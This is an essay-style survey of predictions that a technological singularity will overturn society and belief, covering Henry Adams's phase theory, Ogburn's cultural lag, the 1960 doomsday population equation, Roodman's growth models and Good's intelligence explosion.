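# Predictions that a technological singularity will abruptly overturn society and belief

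## What the predictions claim

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs cannot go on as before. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a formula stops giving a usable value, for instance because the value becomes infinite. Writers have predicted such a break for more than a century. Some based the prediction on growth in energy use, population or computing power, and since the 1960s many have based it on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. Some also predict that the break would extend beyond the economy and sweep away existing religions, political ideologies and ideas of what a person is.

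By 2026, people who run AI companies had begun to speak of the singularity in the present tense. In July, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quoted Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying, "We're now, like, in the singularity." In December he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026), which notes that the term has no agreed threshold or set date. Altman's December statement put the singularity in the future, five months after he had said it was under way, which suggests how loosely people use the word.

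### Three claims in one

People who predict that a singularity will overturn belief claim that technology will advance suddenly, that this will overturn society, and that the social upheaval will overturn belief systems. A belief system is a group's shared, connected set of convictions about the world, value and the self, such as a religion, a political ideology or a moral outlook.

An abrupt advance in technology need not abruptly change society or belief. If a machine that could do any office job for a hundredth of the wage went on sale next year, licensing laws, unions and cautious managers might still keep it out of most offices for thirty years, giving the labour market a generation to adjust without society being overturned. If firms instead bought the machine at once and half of all office workers lost their jobs within two years, that would overturn society by any reasonable standard.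 Yet the dismissed workers could still go to the same churches, vote for the same parties and believe that a decent adult works for a living. Some would probably hold those convictions more strongly than before.

Each claim therefore needs its own support, and support for the first is the easiest to find. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) contains a lecture that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave to economists and bankers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. He cites AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. All of this is evidence about technology. On belief, he predicts that AI will "cause us all to ask deep philosophical questions" about how to develop it further, but people can ask such questions for a long time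 without giving up their beliefs.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Arguments for a jump in technology often start from a growth curve, and the conclusion depends heavily on which curve is chosen. Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 10 years reaches 2 after a decade, 4 after two decades and 1,024 after a century. After a thousand years it has 31 digits but is still finite. No year on the curve is special, because the quantity doubles in every decade.

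In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes 10 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20 years. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 20 years, so the formula reaches infinity on a specific date.

| Year | Doubling every 10 years | Doubling times of 10, 5, 2.5 … years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
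| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 18.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite |

For the first ten years, an observer with slightly noisy data could hardly tell the two apart, but their growth rates differ. An exponential quantity *x* grows in proportion to its size, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, so its percentage growth rate stays constant. The hyperbolic quantity in the table grows in proportion to the square of its size, d*x*/d*t* = *x*²/20, so its percentage growth rate rises from 5% a year when *x* is 1 to 10% when *x* is 2 and 20% when *x* is 4. The solution is *x* = 20/(20 − *t*), which is undefined at year 20 because the denominator is zero.

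Feedback is the usual explanation for why doubling times would shrink in the real world. In Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a blog essay on the history of growth, more people invent more technology, and better technology feeds more people. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, works through an economic version. Its toy economy begins with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling the labour, capital and skills amounts to building a second copy of the economy, which doubles output. Doubling the technology doubles output again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input triples, from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology stood still,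 the economy could not speed up in this way.

Roodman also fitted a curve of this family, with random shocks added, to estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The curve matched the record far better than an exponential did, and it reached infinity at a median date of 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047. He cites the economist Robert Solow's point that passing any bound eventually is very different from doing so by a particular date. Growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the fitted model predicts from earlier history.

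Roodman gives reasons why a real economy would not reach infinite output. Inventions take time to spread, so growth comes in finite steps, which can produce very large numbers but never an infinite one. When he adds natural resources that the economy can use up, the boom drains them and output collapses. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, for whom singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". That reading seems right. A good hyperbolic fit is a reason to think that the present pattern cannot last much beyond a certain date, but it doesn't show whether an explosion, a collapse or a levelling-off comes next.

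### Three meanings of "singularity"

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007) that people were mashing three separate ideas into "Singularity paste". For each idea, he set out a core claim and a bolder "strong claim".

The idea of accelerating change is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who expect the next fifty years to bring only as much change as the last fifty will underestimate it. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when a given machine will arrive. Yudkowsky names the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate. An exponential curve has no mathematical singularity, so a forecaster who uses one has to date the singularity another way, usually by when the curve reaches a threshold such as the computing power of a human brain.

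A prediction horizon is a point in the future beyond which present models are said to give no forecast. Yudkowsky calls it the "event horizon", after the boundary of a black hole, and credits the idea to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. The core claim is that minds smarter than ours would make a future different in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do would require being as smart as it is. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, arguing that anyone who could foresee its moves could play at its level. The example also suggests a limit to the strong claim, since a spectator who cannot foresee any of the moves can still forecast the winner with some confidence.

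In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would do so again and again, faster each time, in a runaway process called an intelligence explosion. The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence leads to more technology, in a loop. The strong claim adds a condition borrowed from nuclear physics, that each improvement must set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in all, counting itself, and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides the loop into three, in which AI improves software, chip designs or chip production. The software loop would probably run first and fastest, since new factories take a long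 time to build.

Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of components on a chip, to predict what computers will be like in 2099. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, that person contradicts the prediction horizon by forecasting past it, and also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because progress would by then have far exceeded the old curve.

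For the same reason, evidence for one meaning is not evidence for another. Decades of falling chip prices support accelerating change, but human engineers led that work, so we can't infer from it whether each improvement a machine made to itself would lead to an average of 0.9 further improvements or 1.1. A confirmed runaway would show that progress can be very fast, but fast progress can still be predictable. The prediction horizon depends on how far a mind exceeds ours, not on how quickly it got there. If AI took two centuries to surpass human ability, with no acceleration or explosion, Vinge's argument would apply just as well once it did.

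Writers were still mixing these meanings in 2026. ABC News explained the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described it as the moment machines begin "accelerating their own evolution". Both describe the intelligence explosion, or at least its first stage. Clark titled his lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" and quoted Vinge on "a point where our models must be discarded". But he then forecast that science as a whole would speed up in the coming years, which he could not do if he had discarded his models. He presumably means accelerating change, caused partly by AI's role in its own development. Altman came closer to the event horizon meaning in December. By Sanders' account, he wants limits on how far AI outstrips people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about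 the future". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, objects to the singular noun. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that progress on them is uneven, so he doubts there will be "a single magic moment".

### Two senses of "catastrophic"

Predictions of a singularity often describe the change as catastrophic. This word too has two meanings, since a catastrophe is ordinarily a disaster but in mathematics is a sudden jump from one state to another while the forces behind it change only gradually. The French mathematician René Thom published a theory of such jumps in 1972, and Christopher Zeeman's *Catastrophe Theory* explained it to a wide readership in 1976 with the example of a dog.

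Rage makes a dog attack and fear makes it flee. In a dog that feels both, calm is the least likely behaviour. If an enraged dog grows slowly more afraid, it keeps attacking almost as before until a little more fear makes it suddenly turn and run. It attacks again only after its fear falls well below the level at which it fled. Mathematicians call this difference between the two switching points hysteresis.

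Zeeman applied the same picture to public opinion. When a nation faces both a grave threat and a high cost of war, opinion splits into hawks and doves, and support for negotiation disappears. This extension is suggestive at best. Critics in the late 1970s attacked such uses of the theory in biology and the social sciences as badly reasoned and exaggerated, and no one can measure the pressure on a creed the way an experimenter measures the temperature of water.

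Calling a coming change in belief catastrophic may mean that it will be terrible, or that it will be sudden and hard to reverse, and these claims need different evidence. Soil erosion can ruin a country over two centuries without any sudden change, while water changes suddenly when it boils and harms nobody. A sudden change also does not need an accelerating cause. Steady technical change could in principle push a belief system past a threshold, and very rapid technical change might not push it that far.

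### Five routes to changed belief

Technology cannot act on a conviction directly, so a prediction about belief needs some route from the one to the other. Writers on the subject have proposed five:

- Discoveries refute a belief, as the telescope helped to do for an Earth-centred cosmos.
- The economic basis of a belief disappears, as might happen to an ethic of hard work once machines do the work.
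- Ideas circulate faster, an effect that Roodman ascribes to the printing press and the World Wide Web.
- Machines persuade people, for example when a chatbot argues someone out of a conviction or into one.
- Technology alters minds themselves, through implants or copying, say, until old ideas of the self no longer fit the beings who hold them.

Refutation, faster circulation and machine persuasion could change belief a great deal without any break in society, since all three could work on people whose jobs and governments stay the same. The economic route requires at least part of such a break. Altering minds requires the most radical technology of the five routes, but it would also have the deepest effect, because it would change the believer as well as the belief. Faster circulation and machine persuasion could either strengthen or weaken religious belief, since a preacher can use a printing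 press or a chatbot as readily as a sceptic can.

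## Henry Adams and the phases of thought, 1904 to 1922

The American historian Henry Adams (1838–1918) made one of the earliest attempts to date such a break. At the Paris Exposition of 1900 he sat for hours watching the dynamos, machines that turned the motion of steam engines into electric current. He wrote to his friend John Hay, the Secretary of State, that the period from 1900 to 1930 would "break its damned neck" if it tried to keep up its speed. Hatch argues in *History, Science, and Metaphor* that the dynamos did not surprise Adams, who had already tried to explain history by great men and then by economics, and was looking for a physical quantity to replace them.

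### Coal and the law of acceleration

Adams settled on coal as his measure. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography *The Education of Henry Adams*, he estimated that the power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold rise. Some of that came from better engines. He reckoned that an engine of 1900 got three to four times as much work out of each ton as one of 1840, so the tonnage had to grow only 16 to 21 times, doubling every fourteen or fifteen years. As a test, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer of 1905, halved it for each ten years back, and arrived at 234 horsepower for 1835. The test is weak because he didn't compare the result with an actual ship of 1835.

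Doubling every ten years is exponential growth, so it gives no date for a break. For the centuries before 1800, for which he had no statistics, Adams suggested a "formula of squares", in which the force acting on society in one century is the square of the force in the century before. He admitted that "any other formula would do as well". Under the formula of squares, the doubling time halves every century, but the force stays finite in every year, unlike the population equation of 1960, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

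Adams then turned from force to the mind. He expected every American alive in 2000 to control unlimited power and to find the nineteenth century as childlike as the fourth. One more generation of acceleration, he wrote, "would require a new social mind". He thought the human mind, which had coped with new forces for five or ten thousand years, might do so again, "but it would need to jump".

Adams had no series of figures for the growth of thought comparable to his series for coal. The closest he came was to say that the number of people pursuing science had grown from a few scores or hundreds in 1838 to many thousands in 1905, and that the average person could no longer follow them. He based the jump on an analogy with moving bodies, which settles little. Adams allowed that the mind might swing into a new equilibrium like a comet rounding the sun, burn up like a meteor, settle down like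 the gas from an explosion, or stop growing like a plant.

### Thought as water

Five years later, Adams tried to describe the jump more exactly in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which he dated 1 January 1909. The *American Historical Review* refused it, as Young (2001) recounts in *Henry Adams*. Adams's brother Brooks published it after Adams's death, in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919).

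Adams took the title from the phase rule of the American physicist Willard Gibbs. The rule, *F* = *C* − *P* + 2, gives the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that can vary freely (*F*) when a mixture of *C* substances exists in *P* phases at once. For pure water (*C* = 1), the liquid by itself can exist over a range of temperatures and pressures (*F* = 2), but ice, liquid and vapour can exist together only at one exact temperature and pressure (*F* = 0). Adams wanted a simpler fact from the physics, that a substance heated past a critical point changes abruptly into another phase.

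Adams treated human thought as a substance whose phase depends on pressure, temperature and volume. He replaced pressure with attraction, the pull that nature's usable forces exert on people, and temperature with acceleration, but he kept volume. He argued that as people mastered more forces, attraction and acceleration rose together until thought passed into a new phase, as water turns to steam.

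The French philosopher Auguste Comte had already divided the history of thought into theological, metaphysical and positive (that is, scientific) stages. Adams kept the idea of stages and drew new boundaries:

- In the religious phase, which ran from the beginnings of human thought to 1600, people explained the world by unseen powers that they had to obey.
- In the mechanical phase, from 1600 to 1900, they explained it by matter in motion.
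- The electric phase, from 1900, began with ideas that ordinary educated people could not picture. In 1850 they could understand Darwin, Adams wrote, but they could not understand the physicist James Clerk Maxwell.
- In the ethereal phase, named after the medium that physicists then supposed to carry light, thought would have only itself to study, as pure mathematics and metaphysics.

Adams's phase boundaries leave out much of what most people would call a change of belief. He did not count the shift from many gods to one, because believers still obeyed an unseen power, so the rise of Christianity and Islam falls within a single phase. His evidence for the electric phase was the dismay of physicists and chemists at the discovery of radium, which is evidence only about a small profession.

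The only change of phase with a good historical record was slow. Adams placed the passage from religious to mechanical thought between 1500 and 1700, and he conceded that society had moved from phase to phase without noticing, except in "slow social and political revolutions". A change that takes two centuries is sudden compared with the whole of human history, but no one lived long enough to see all of it.

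### The dates 1921 and 2025

To date the next changes Adams assumed that the average motion of thought in each phase is the square of the motion in the phase before. He gave sample values of 36 for the religious phase and 1,296 for the mechanical. The twentieth century would then have 1,296², or about 1.7 million, which on his graph was as good as a vertical line. He applied the same rule to time in reverse, so that each phase lasts the square root of the one before:

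- religious phase: 300² = 90,000 years, ending in 1600
- mechanical phase: 300 years, ending in 1900
- electric phase: √300 ≈ 17.3 years (Adams wrote "about seventeen years and a half"), ending in 1917
- ethereal phase: √17.3 ≈ 4.2 years, ending in 1921

Thought would therefore come "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. Adams added that a physicist might want to extend the mechanical phase by a century, but he thought the difference negligible. The mechanical phase would then last 400 years and end in 2000, followed by an electric phase of √400 = 20 years and an ethereal phase of √20 ≈ 4.5 years, which moves the limit to about 2025.

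The calculation fails because the square root of a duration depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 months is 60 months, or 5 years, where Adams got more than 17. The same history gives a different future for each unit:

| Unit | Religious phase | Electric phase | Ethereal phase | Limit of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 900 years | 173 years | 132 years | about 2205 |
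| Decades | 9,000 years | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Years | 90,000 years | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| Months | 1,080,000 years | 5 years | 7.7 months | 1905 |
| Days | about 33 million years | 331 days | 18 days | December 1900 |

If Adams had measured the phases in months instead of years, his rule would have placed the limit of thought more than three years before he finished the essay. A rule that divided each phase by a fixed number would not depend on the unit, since a tenth of 300 years is thirty years however it is measured. His own rule can be made independent of the unit only by writing it as √(previous phase × 1 year), and he gave no reason for using one year rather than some other length of time.

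The series does not end in 1921 either. Taking further square roots gives phases of about 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 years, and later phases approach one year without falling below it. Because every phase lasts more than a year, the series never converges on a final date. Adams set the limit himself by stopping at the ethereal phase, because he could conceive of nothing subtler than thought about thought.

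Young finds the source of the square root "something of a mystery" and guesses that it came from Gibbs, but Gibbs's rule contains no durations or roots. Adams appealed to "the usual electric law of squares". Under the familiar law of that kind, the force between two charges falls with the square of the distance between them. That law has no bearing on how long a period of history should last.

### Physics, metaphor or irony

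Adams offered two accounts of what would follow the limit. Thought might settle into an indefinitely long stationary period, like the one the philosopher John Stuart Mill had foreseen, and then "the current would merely cease to flow". Or people might go on to control "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale", with results as surprising as the change from worm to butterfly. He did not say what people would believe in either case.

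Scholars disagree about how seriously to take Adams's theory. Hatch reads him as a believer in mechanical laws of history, and compares him with the inventor Nikola Tesla, who in 1900 also described humanity as a mass driven by a force. Tesla drew cheerful conclusions about food, peace and work from much the same physics, which suggests that the physics was not the source of Adams's gloom. Burich (1991), in *Henry Adams' Annis Mirabilis*, sees him as a modernist who had given up on smooth, predictable laws. In 1900 Adams had noted that history changed course in 1830, 1860 and 1890, and that the next term was "not 1920, but infinity". Burich calls such points singularities in the mathematical sense.

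Young thinks much of the essay is "manifestly nonsense" if taken literally. He favors the advice of another Adams scholar, J. C. Levenson, to forget the chemistry and keep the analogy. He also finds value in the worry that change may become too fast for people to understand and control. He considers whether Adams meant his late essays ironically, and answers that any irony is too obscure to work. Brooks Adams remembered that his brother "dearly loved paradox" but was "intensely serious" about his philosophy. That fits the essay, in which Adams says he is guessing for amusement and leaves the real formula to the physicists. Adams seems to have been serious about the idea of phases but not firmly committed to the numbers.

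Adams's friend, the philosopher William James, objected to the method itself. In a letter that Young quotes, James told Adams that fitting a curve through points "applies only to what is done and over", because the future may contain genuine novelties. Some soon appeared. By 1921 most physicists had dropped the ether, the substance after which Adams had named his last phase. Helen Thompson, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?*, points out that the dynamo only carried the heat of coal from one place to another, and that Adams overlooked navies' move from coal to oil, the energy change that mattered most in world politics. The growth he measured also slowed, and energy use per person in the United States levelled off in the 1970s.

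### The "Adams curve"

Soon after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared, the foreign-policy writer Walter Russell Mead revived the 2025 date in an essay published with the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. He called the steepening rise in human power the "Adams curve". Mead wrote that Adams expected the gap between pure thought and the material world to close around 2025, and that ChatGPT "beat his predictions by a few years".

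Mead does not mention that Adams first calculated the date as 1921, or that he used square roots to get both dates. When a forecaster names two years more than a century apart, there is a fair chance that something important will happen near one of them. ChatGPT is also a poor test of Adams's curve, because the curve measured physical force and Adams had said nothing about machines that write.

Mead is more persuasive on politics. He argues that expecting a singularity, whether utopia or extinction, already changes how people behave, because those who believe their opponents could destroy civilisation begin to doubt that those opponents should have free speech or be allowed to win elections. A widespread belief that a singularity is near would be enough to change beliefs in this way, even if none occurred.

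In a May 2023 follow-up essay, *You Are Not Destined to Live in Quiet Times*, he adds that technology and culture do not always change at the same pace. He writes that American parties, schools and courts took shape before the internet, and that many political ideas also reflect earlier conditions.

### Ogburn and cultural lag

The American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn had built a theory around that delay a century earlier, in *Social Change* (1922). He held that the "material culture" of tools, factories and goods usually changes first, and that the "adaptive culture" of laws, customs and beliefs that people use to manage it changes later. He called the delay cultural lag, and the period in between one of maladjustment. Adams, by contrast, had imagined thought leaping forward with the forces people mastered. A review by Allport (1924), also called *Social Change*, gives the family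 as an example of cultural lag. The move from farming to industry disrupted family life until compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws developed to deal with the problems.

Ogburn's most careful case concerned injuries at work. Under the old common law, an injured American worker had to sue the employer for negligence. The employer could argue that the worker had accepted the risk, had been careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. These rules did limited harm while industry was small, but by 1870 about 3.5 million American men worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade. Ogburn applied a later death rate of one per thousand and estimated 3,500 fatal accidents in that year, and 300,000 between 1870 and 1910.

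Some states softened the old rules in those decades, but not enough. In one New York study of 902 cases of temporary disability, 397 of the injured received nothing. Germany adopted workmen's compensation, which pays the injured without a lawsuit over negligence, in the 1880s, but it reached most industrial states only around 1915. Ogburn judged that the United States had needed such laws by some point between 1850 and 1870, so he put the lag at about half a century.

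If a lag of that length stayed fixed while technology sped up, the mismatch would grow. At Adams's rate of one doubling every ten years, a law fifty years out of date suits a society with one thirty-second of the present power. Rapid technical change could therefore greatly strain old beliefs and institutions long before it replaced them.

The length of a lag depends partly on the judgement of whoever measures it. Ogburn measured the lag from when he thought compensation laws had become necessary, but an employer in 1870 might have denied that they were necessary at all. For this reason, Briggle and Mitcham object in *Cultural Lag* to the idea that culture simply has to catch up. In their view, adjustment involves a series of decisions about the good life and the ideal society that new machinery does not settle.

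Ogburn's dates also show that a long delay can end quickly. Five states had compensation laws in force at the beginning of 1912, 22 had them by 1915, and 42 of the 48 had them by 1921. Americans kept the old rules through some fifty years of heavy industry and then replaced them almost everywhere within ten years, although factory accidents were not a new problem.

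## Von Neumann, the doomsday equation, Good and Toffler, 1958 to 1970

The word "singularity" entered writing about technology through an obituary. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing, died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a memoir of him the next year. In one sentence, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* describes a conversation about how ever faster technical progress was changing human life. The change, Ulam wrote, gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

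Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence, but it is Ulam's paraphrase from memory, and he doesn't make clear which of the two men used the word "singularity". He gives no date or cause for the break. In mathematics, a function grows beyond any bound at the simplest kind of singularity, such as that of 1/*x* at zero. Arbitrarily close to an essential singularity, a function takes values near any given number. Read strictly, the phrase describes a future that extrapolation can't predict, which is closer to a prediction horizon than to runaway growth. But this was a conversation, and "essential" may have meant only "fundamental".

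Von Neumann's own essay for *Fortune*, *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), is a better guide to what worried him. He argued that the industrial revolution had been fairly safe because new technologies always had more territory to spread into and larger political units to organise them, and that this room had now run out. The new technology therefore seemed to him "in total conflict" with existing political units and concepts. He was writing about strain on nation states over a few decades. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind even in the conversation with Ulam, not machines more intelligent than people.

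Ulam quotes one remark by von Neumann on belief, just before the famous sentence. Von Neumann feared that civilisation might come to value abstract science less, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". He didn't say that technology would cause this. Ulam also wrote that most of von Neumann's forecasts about the approach and course of the Second World War were amazingly correct, but that the calamity he thought extremely likely immediately after the war did not come.

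### The doomsday equation

Two years after the obituary, three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois published a formula that gave a date for doomsday. Their paper, *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), started from the simplest model of a population, d*N*/d*t* = *aN*, where *N* is the number of people and *a* is yearly births minus deaths per person. If *a* is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually assumed that *a* falls as *N* rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and the population of fruit flies in a milk bottle does level off this way.

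Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people might do the opposite, because they can communicate. Creatures that communicate can form coalitions, until the whole species acts like a single player in a game against nature, and a bigger coalition may play better. So they let *a* rise with population. In the simplest case *a* is proportional to *N*, which gives

d*N*/d*t* = *cN*²

for some constant *c*. The easiest way to solve this is to follow 1/*N* instead of *N*. Its rate of change is −(1/*N*²) × d*N*/d*t*, which equals −*c*. The inverse of the population therefore falls by the same amount every year, and a quantity that does that must reach zero on a definite date. When 1/*N* is zero, *N* is infinite. If *T* is the number of years left until that date, then 1/*N* = *cT*, or *N* = 1/(*cT*).

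They did not assume that the feedback had exactly this strength. They left the exponent open and fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, ranging from the time of Christ almost to 1960. The result was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / *T*⁰·⁹⁹

with *T* counted back from 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The estimates differed from the curve by about 7% (the root mean square deviation). On this curve the population doubles in half the time remaining. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the next doubling would take about 34 years, the one after it 17, and the one after that eight and a half.

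The choice of Friday 13 November 2026 was a joke, since the estimate had an error of five and a half years either way. The physicist Victor Yakovenko points out that 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster and colleagues also joked that their readers' great-great-grandchildren would not starve, because technology had always kept up with population growth, but would be "squeezed to death". Their serious purpose was to argue for birth control. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half, or a little over two children per family.

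Some of the 24 estimates were little better than informed guesses, so an error of 7% over two thousand years is less impressive than it sounds. Extending the curve backwards also gives an absurd result, putting the first human being about 200 billion years ago, eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe. According to the paper, Elizabeth I of England could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 110 years.

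A forecaster in Elizabeth's time who extended the population trend of the day would have missed the doomsday equation's date of 2026 by eleven centuries. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the history with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that the simple hyperbola holds only from about 1700 to 2000. Before then, the population followed a slower curve, which reaches infinity in the year 3130. Around 1693 the yearly increase roughly quadrupled. Yakovenko attributes this to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, although most historians date that revolution several decades later.

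### Why the population left the curve

The formula did well for more than thirty years and then failed completely:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

By December 2026, the predicted doomsday of Friday 13 November had passed. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the world population at about 8.3 billion in 2026, growing by less than 1% a year and peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

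The growth rate departed from the formula earlier than the population totals suggest. On the curve, the growth rate is 0.99/*T*, so it should have climbed from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. According to Roodman, the actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968, when the formula gives 1.7%, and has since fallen by more than half. That early surge kept the total above the formula for a generation after growth had begun to slow. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the predicted level in 1994, halfway between the paper and its doomsday. By 2010, when he added the figures since 1960, the data no longer supported the model.

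Both the surge and the slowdown are part of the demographic transition. Medicine and public health cut death rates first, so populations grew quickly, and then people began to have fewer children. The world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

The derivation did not allow for this. Von Foerster and colleagues treated *a*, births minus deaths, as a rough sign of the standard of living, so they expected a more capable humanity to have more surviving children. For most of history that was about right. After the 1960s, living standards kept rising in most of the world while *a* fell. One explanation, from the economist Oded Galor, is that modern technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

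People thus did roughly what the paper had recommended, mostly without the taxes and laws it mentioned, though China used coercion. How many children a couple ought to have is partly a question of belief, and most religions address it. A slow change in what people wanted helped to stop population growth from accelerating, whereas in predictions of a singularity, acceleration usually changes what people want.

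The curve would have failed even if families had not become smaller. In 2020 it required the population to double in three and a half years, which is too short for children to grow up and have children of their own. Yakovenko makes a similar but more general argument. On a hyperbola, the time scale of growth shrinks with the time left before the curve reaches infinity, from 300 years when 300 are left to 60 when 60 are left. He expects the pattern to break down once that time scale is about as short as a human life.

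His replacement for the hyperbola predicts a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. This forecast already looks doubtful. The United Nations' count, which runs slightly above the World Bank series he used, has passed 8.23 billion. The predicted fall would also require an average net loss of about 75 million people a year, but only about 60 million now die each year. His curve falls as steeply as it rose because he chose a symmetrical function, for which he gives no demographic reason.

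### From people to ideas

After the forecast failed, the economist Michael Kremer gave the feedback behind it a better foundation. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) replaced coalitions with inventions. Many farmers can use the same idea at once, unlike a plough, so everyone benefits from the additional inventors in a larger population. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's view that population grows until it has used up the extra food that technology provides. Together they imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, as in the doomsday equation. Equitable Growth, an American research centre, reports that in Kremer's figures this was roughly true from one million BC, when there were perhaps 125,000 people, until 1950.

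Kremer also looked for a test that did not depend on a single curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa, leaving each to rely on its own inventors. If larger populations invent more, the places that began with more people should have been more advanced by the time European ships arrived. The actual order matched this prediction, with Eurasia and Africa first, followed by the Americas, Australia and finally Tasmania. This is stronger evidence than a well-fitting curve, because the predicted order could easily have been wrong. But there are only a handful of cases, and those lands also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

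An exponent measures the strength of the feedback by determining how much the growth rate rises when the quantity doubles. In the doomsday equation, the growth rate doubles too. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind Roodman's fit of world output, gives Kremer's estimate of the exponent as 1.22, which multiplies the growth rate by 2.3. Roodman's own estimate, for output since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55, which multiplies it by about 1.5. Any exponent above zero makes the formula reach infinity on a finite date.

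Small changes in starting conditions or random shocks can greatly change the predicted date. In one of Roodman's simulations, capital, skills and technology all begin at 0.03117 of the starting population, and after a long stagnation the economy explodes around 1800. When they begin at 0.03107, it never takes off. His fitted model, which includes random shocks, also gives widely varying dates. When started in 10,000 BCE, it gives a median explosion date of 1527, but in a sample of twenty runs one economy exploded before 3000 BCE and others had still not exploded by 5000 CE. The forecast of 2047 has a much narrower range because the model starts from the known output of 2019.

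The model also fits the Industrial Revolution poorly. Roodman compared each observation with the model's prediction from earlier data, and output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predicted range. This suggests that the nineteenth century broke the earlier pattern and that no smooth law covering the period can be quite right.

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, asked why the acceleration had stopped. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) notes that the growth of world output sped up a great deal over ten thousand years, but output per person in the richest economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. Extra output used to feed extra people, whose ideas raised output further. After the demographic transition, extra output went into higher incomes instead. The post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*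 adds that if new ideas grow steadily harder to find, an economy needs more and more researchers to keep its growth constant.

The blogger Scott Alexander drew the same conclusion in his Slate Star Codex essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*. He added that AI might restore the feedback loop, since money could then buy researchers directly. "Cancelled" is a little strong, as no population could have followed the hyperbola to infinity. But the argument explains why people who had seen the doomsday equation fail could still take a later singularity seriously.

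### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had worked on German ciphers with the computing pioneer Alan Turing during the war, described a loop made of machines, so a falling birth rate would not interrupt it. Turing had said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", a remark that Muehlhauser (2012) includes in a timeline of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good (1959) added a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, writing that a good enough machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would follow, ending in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

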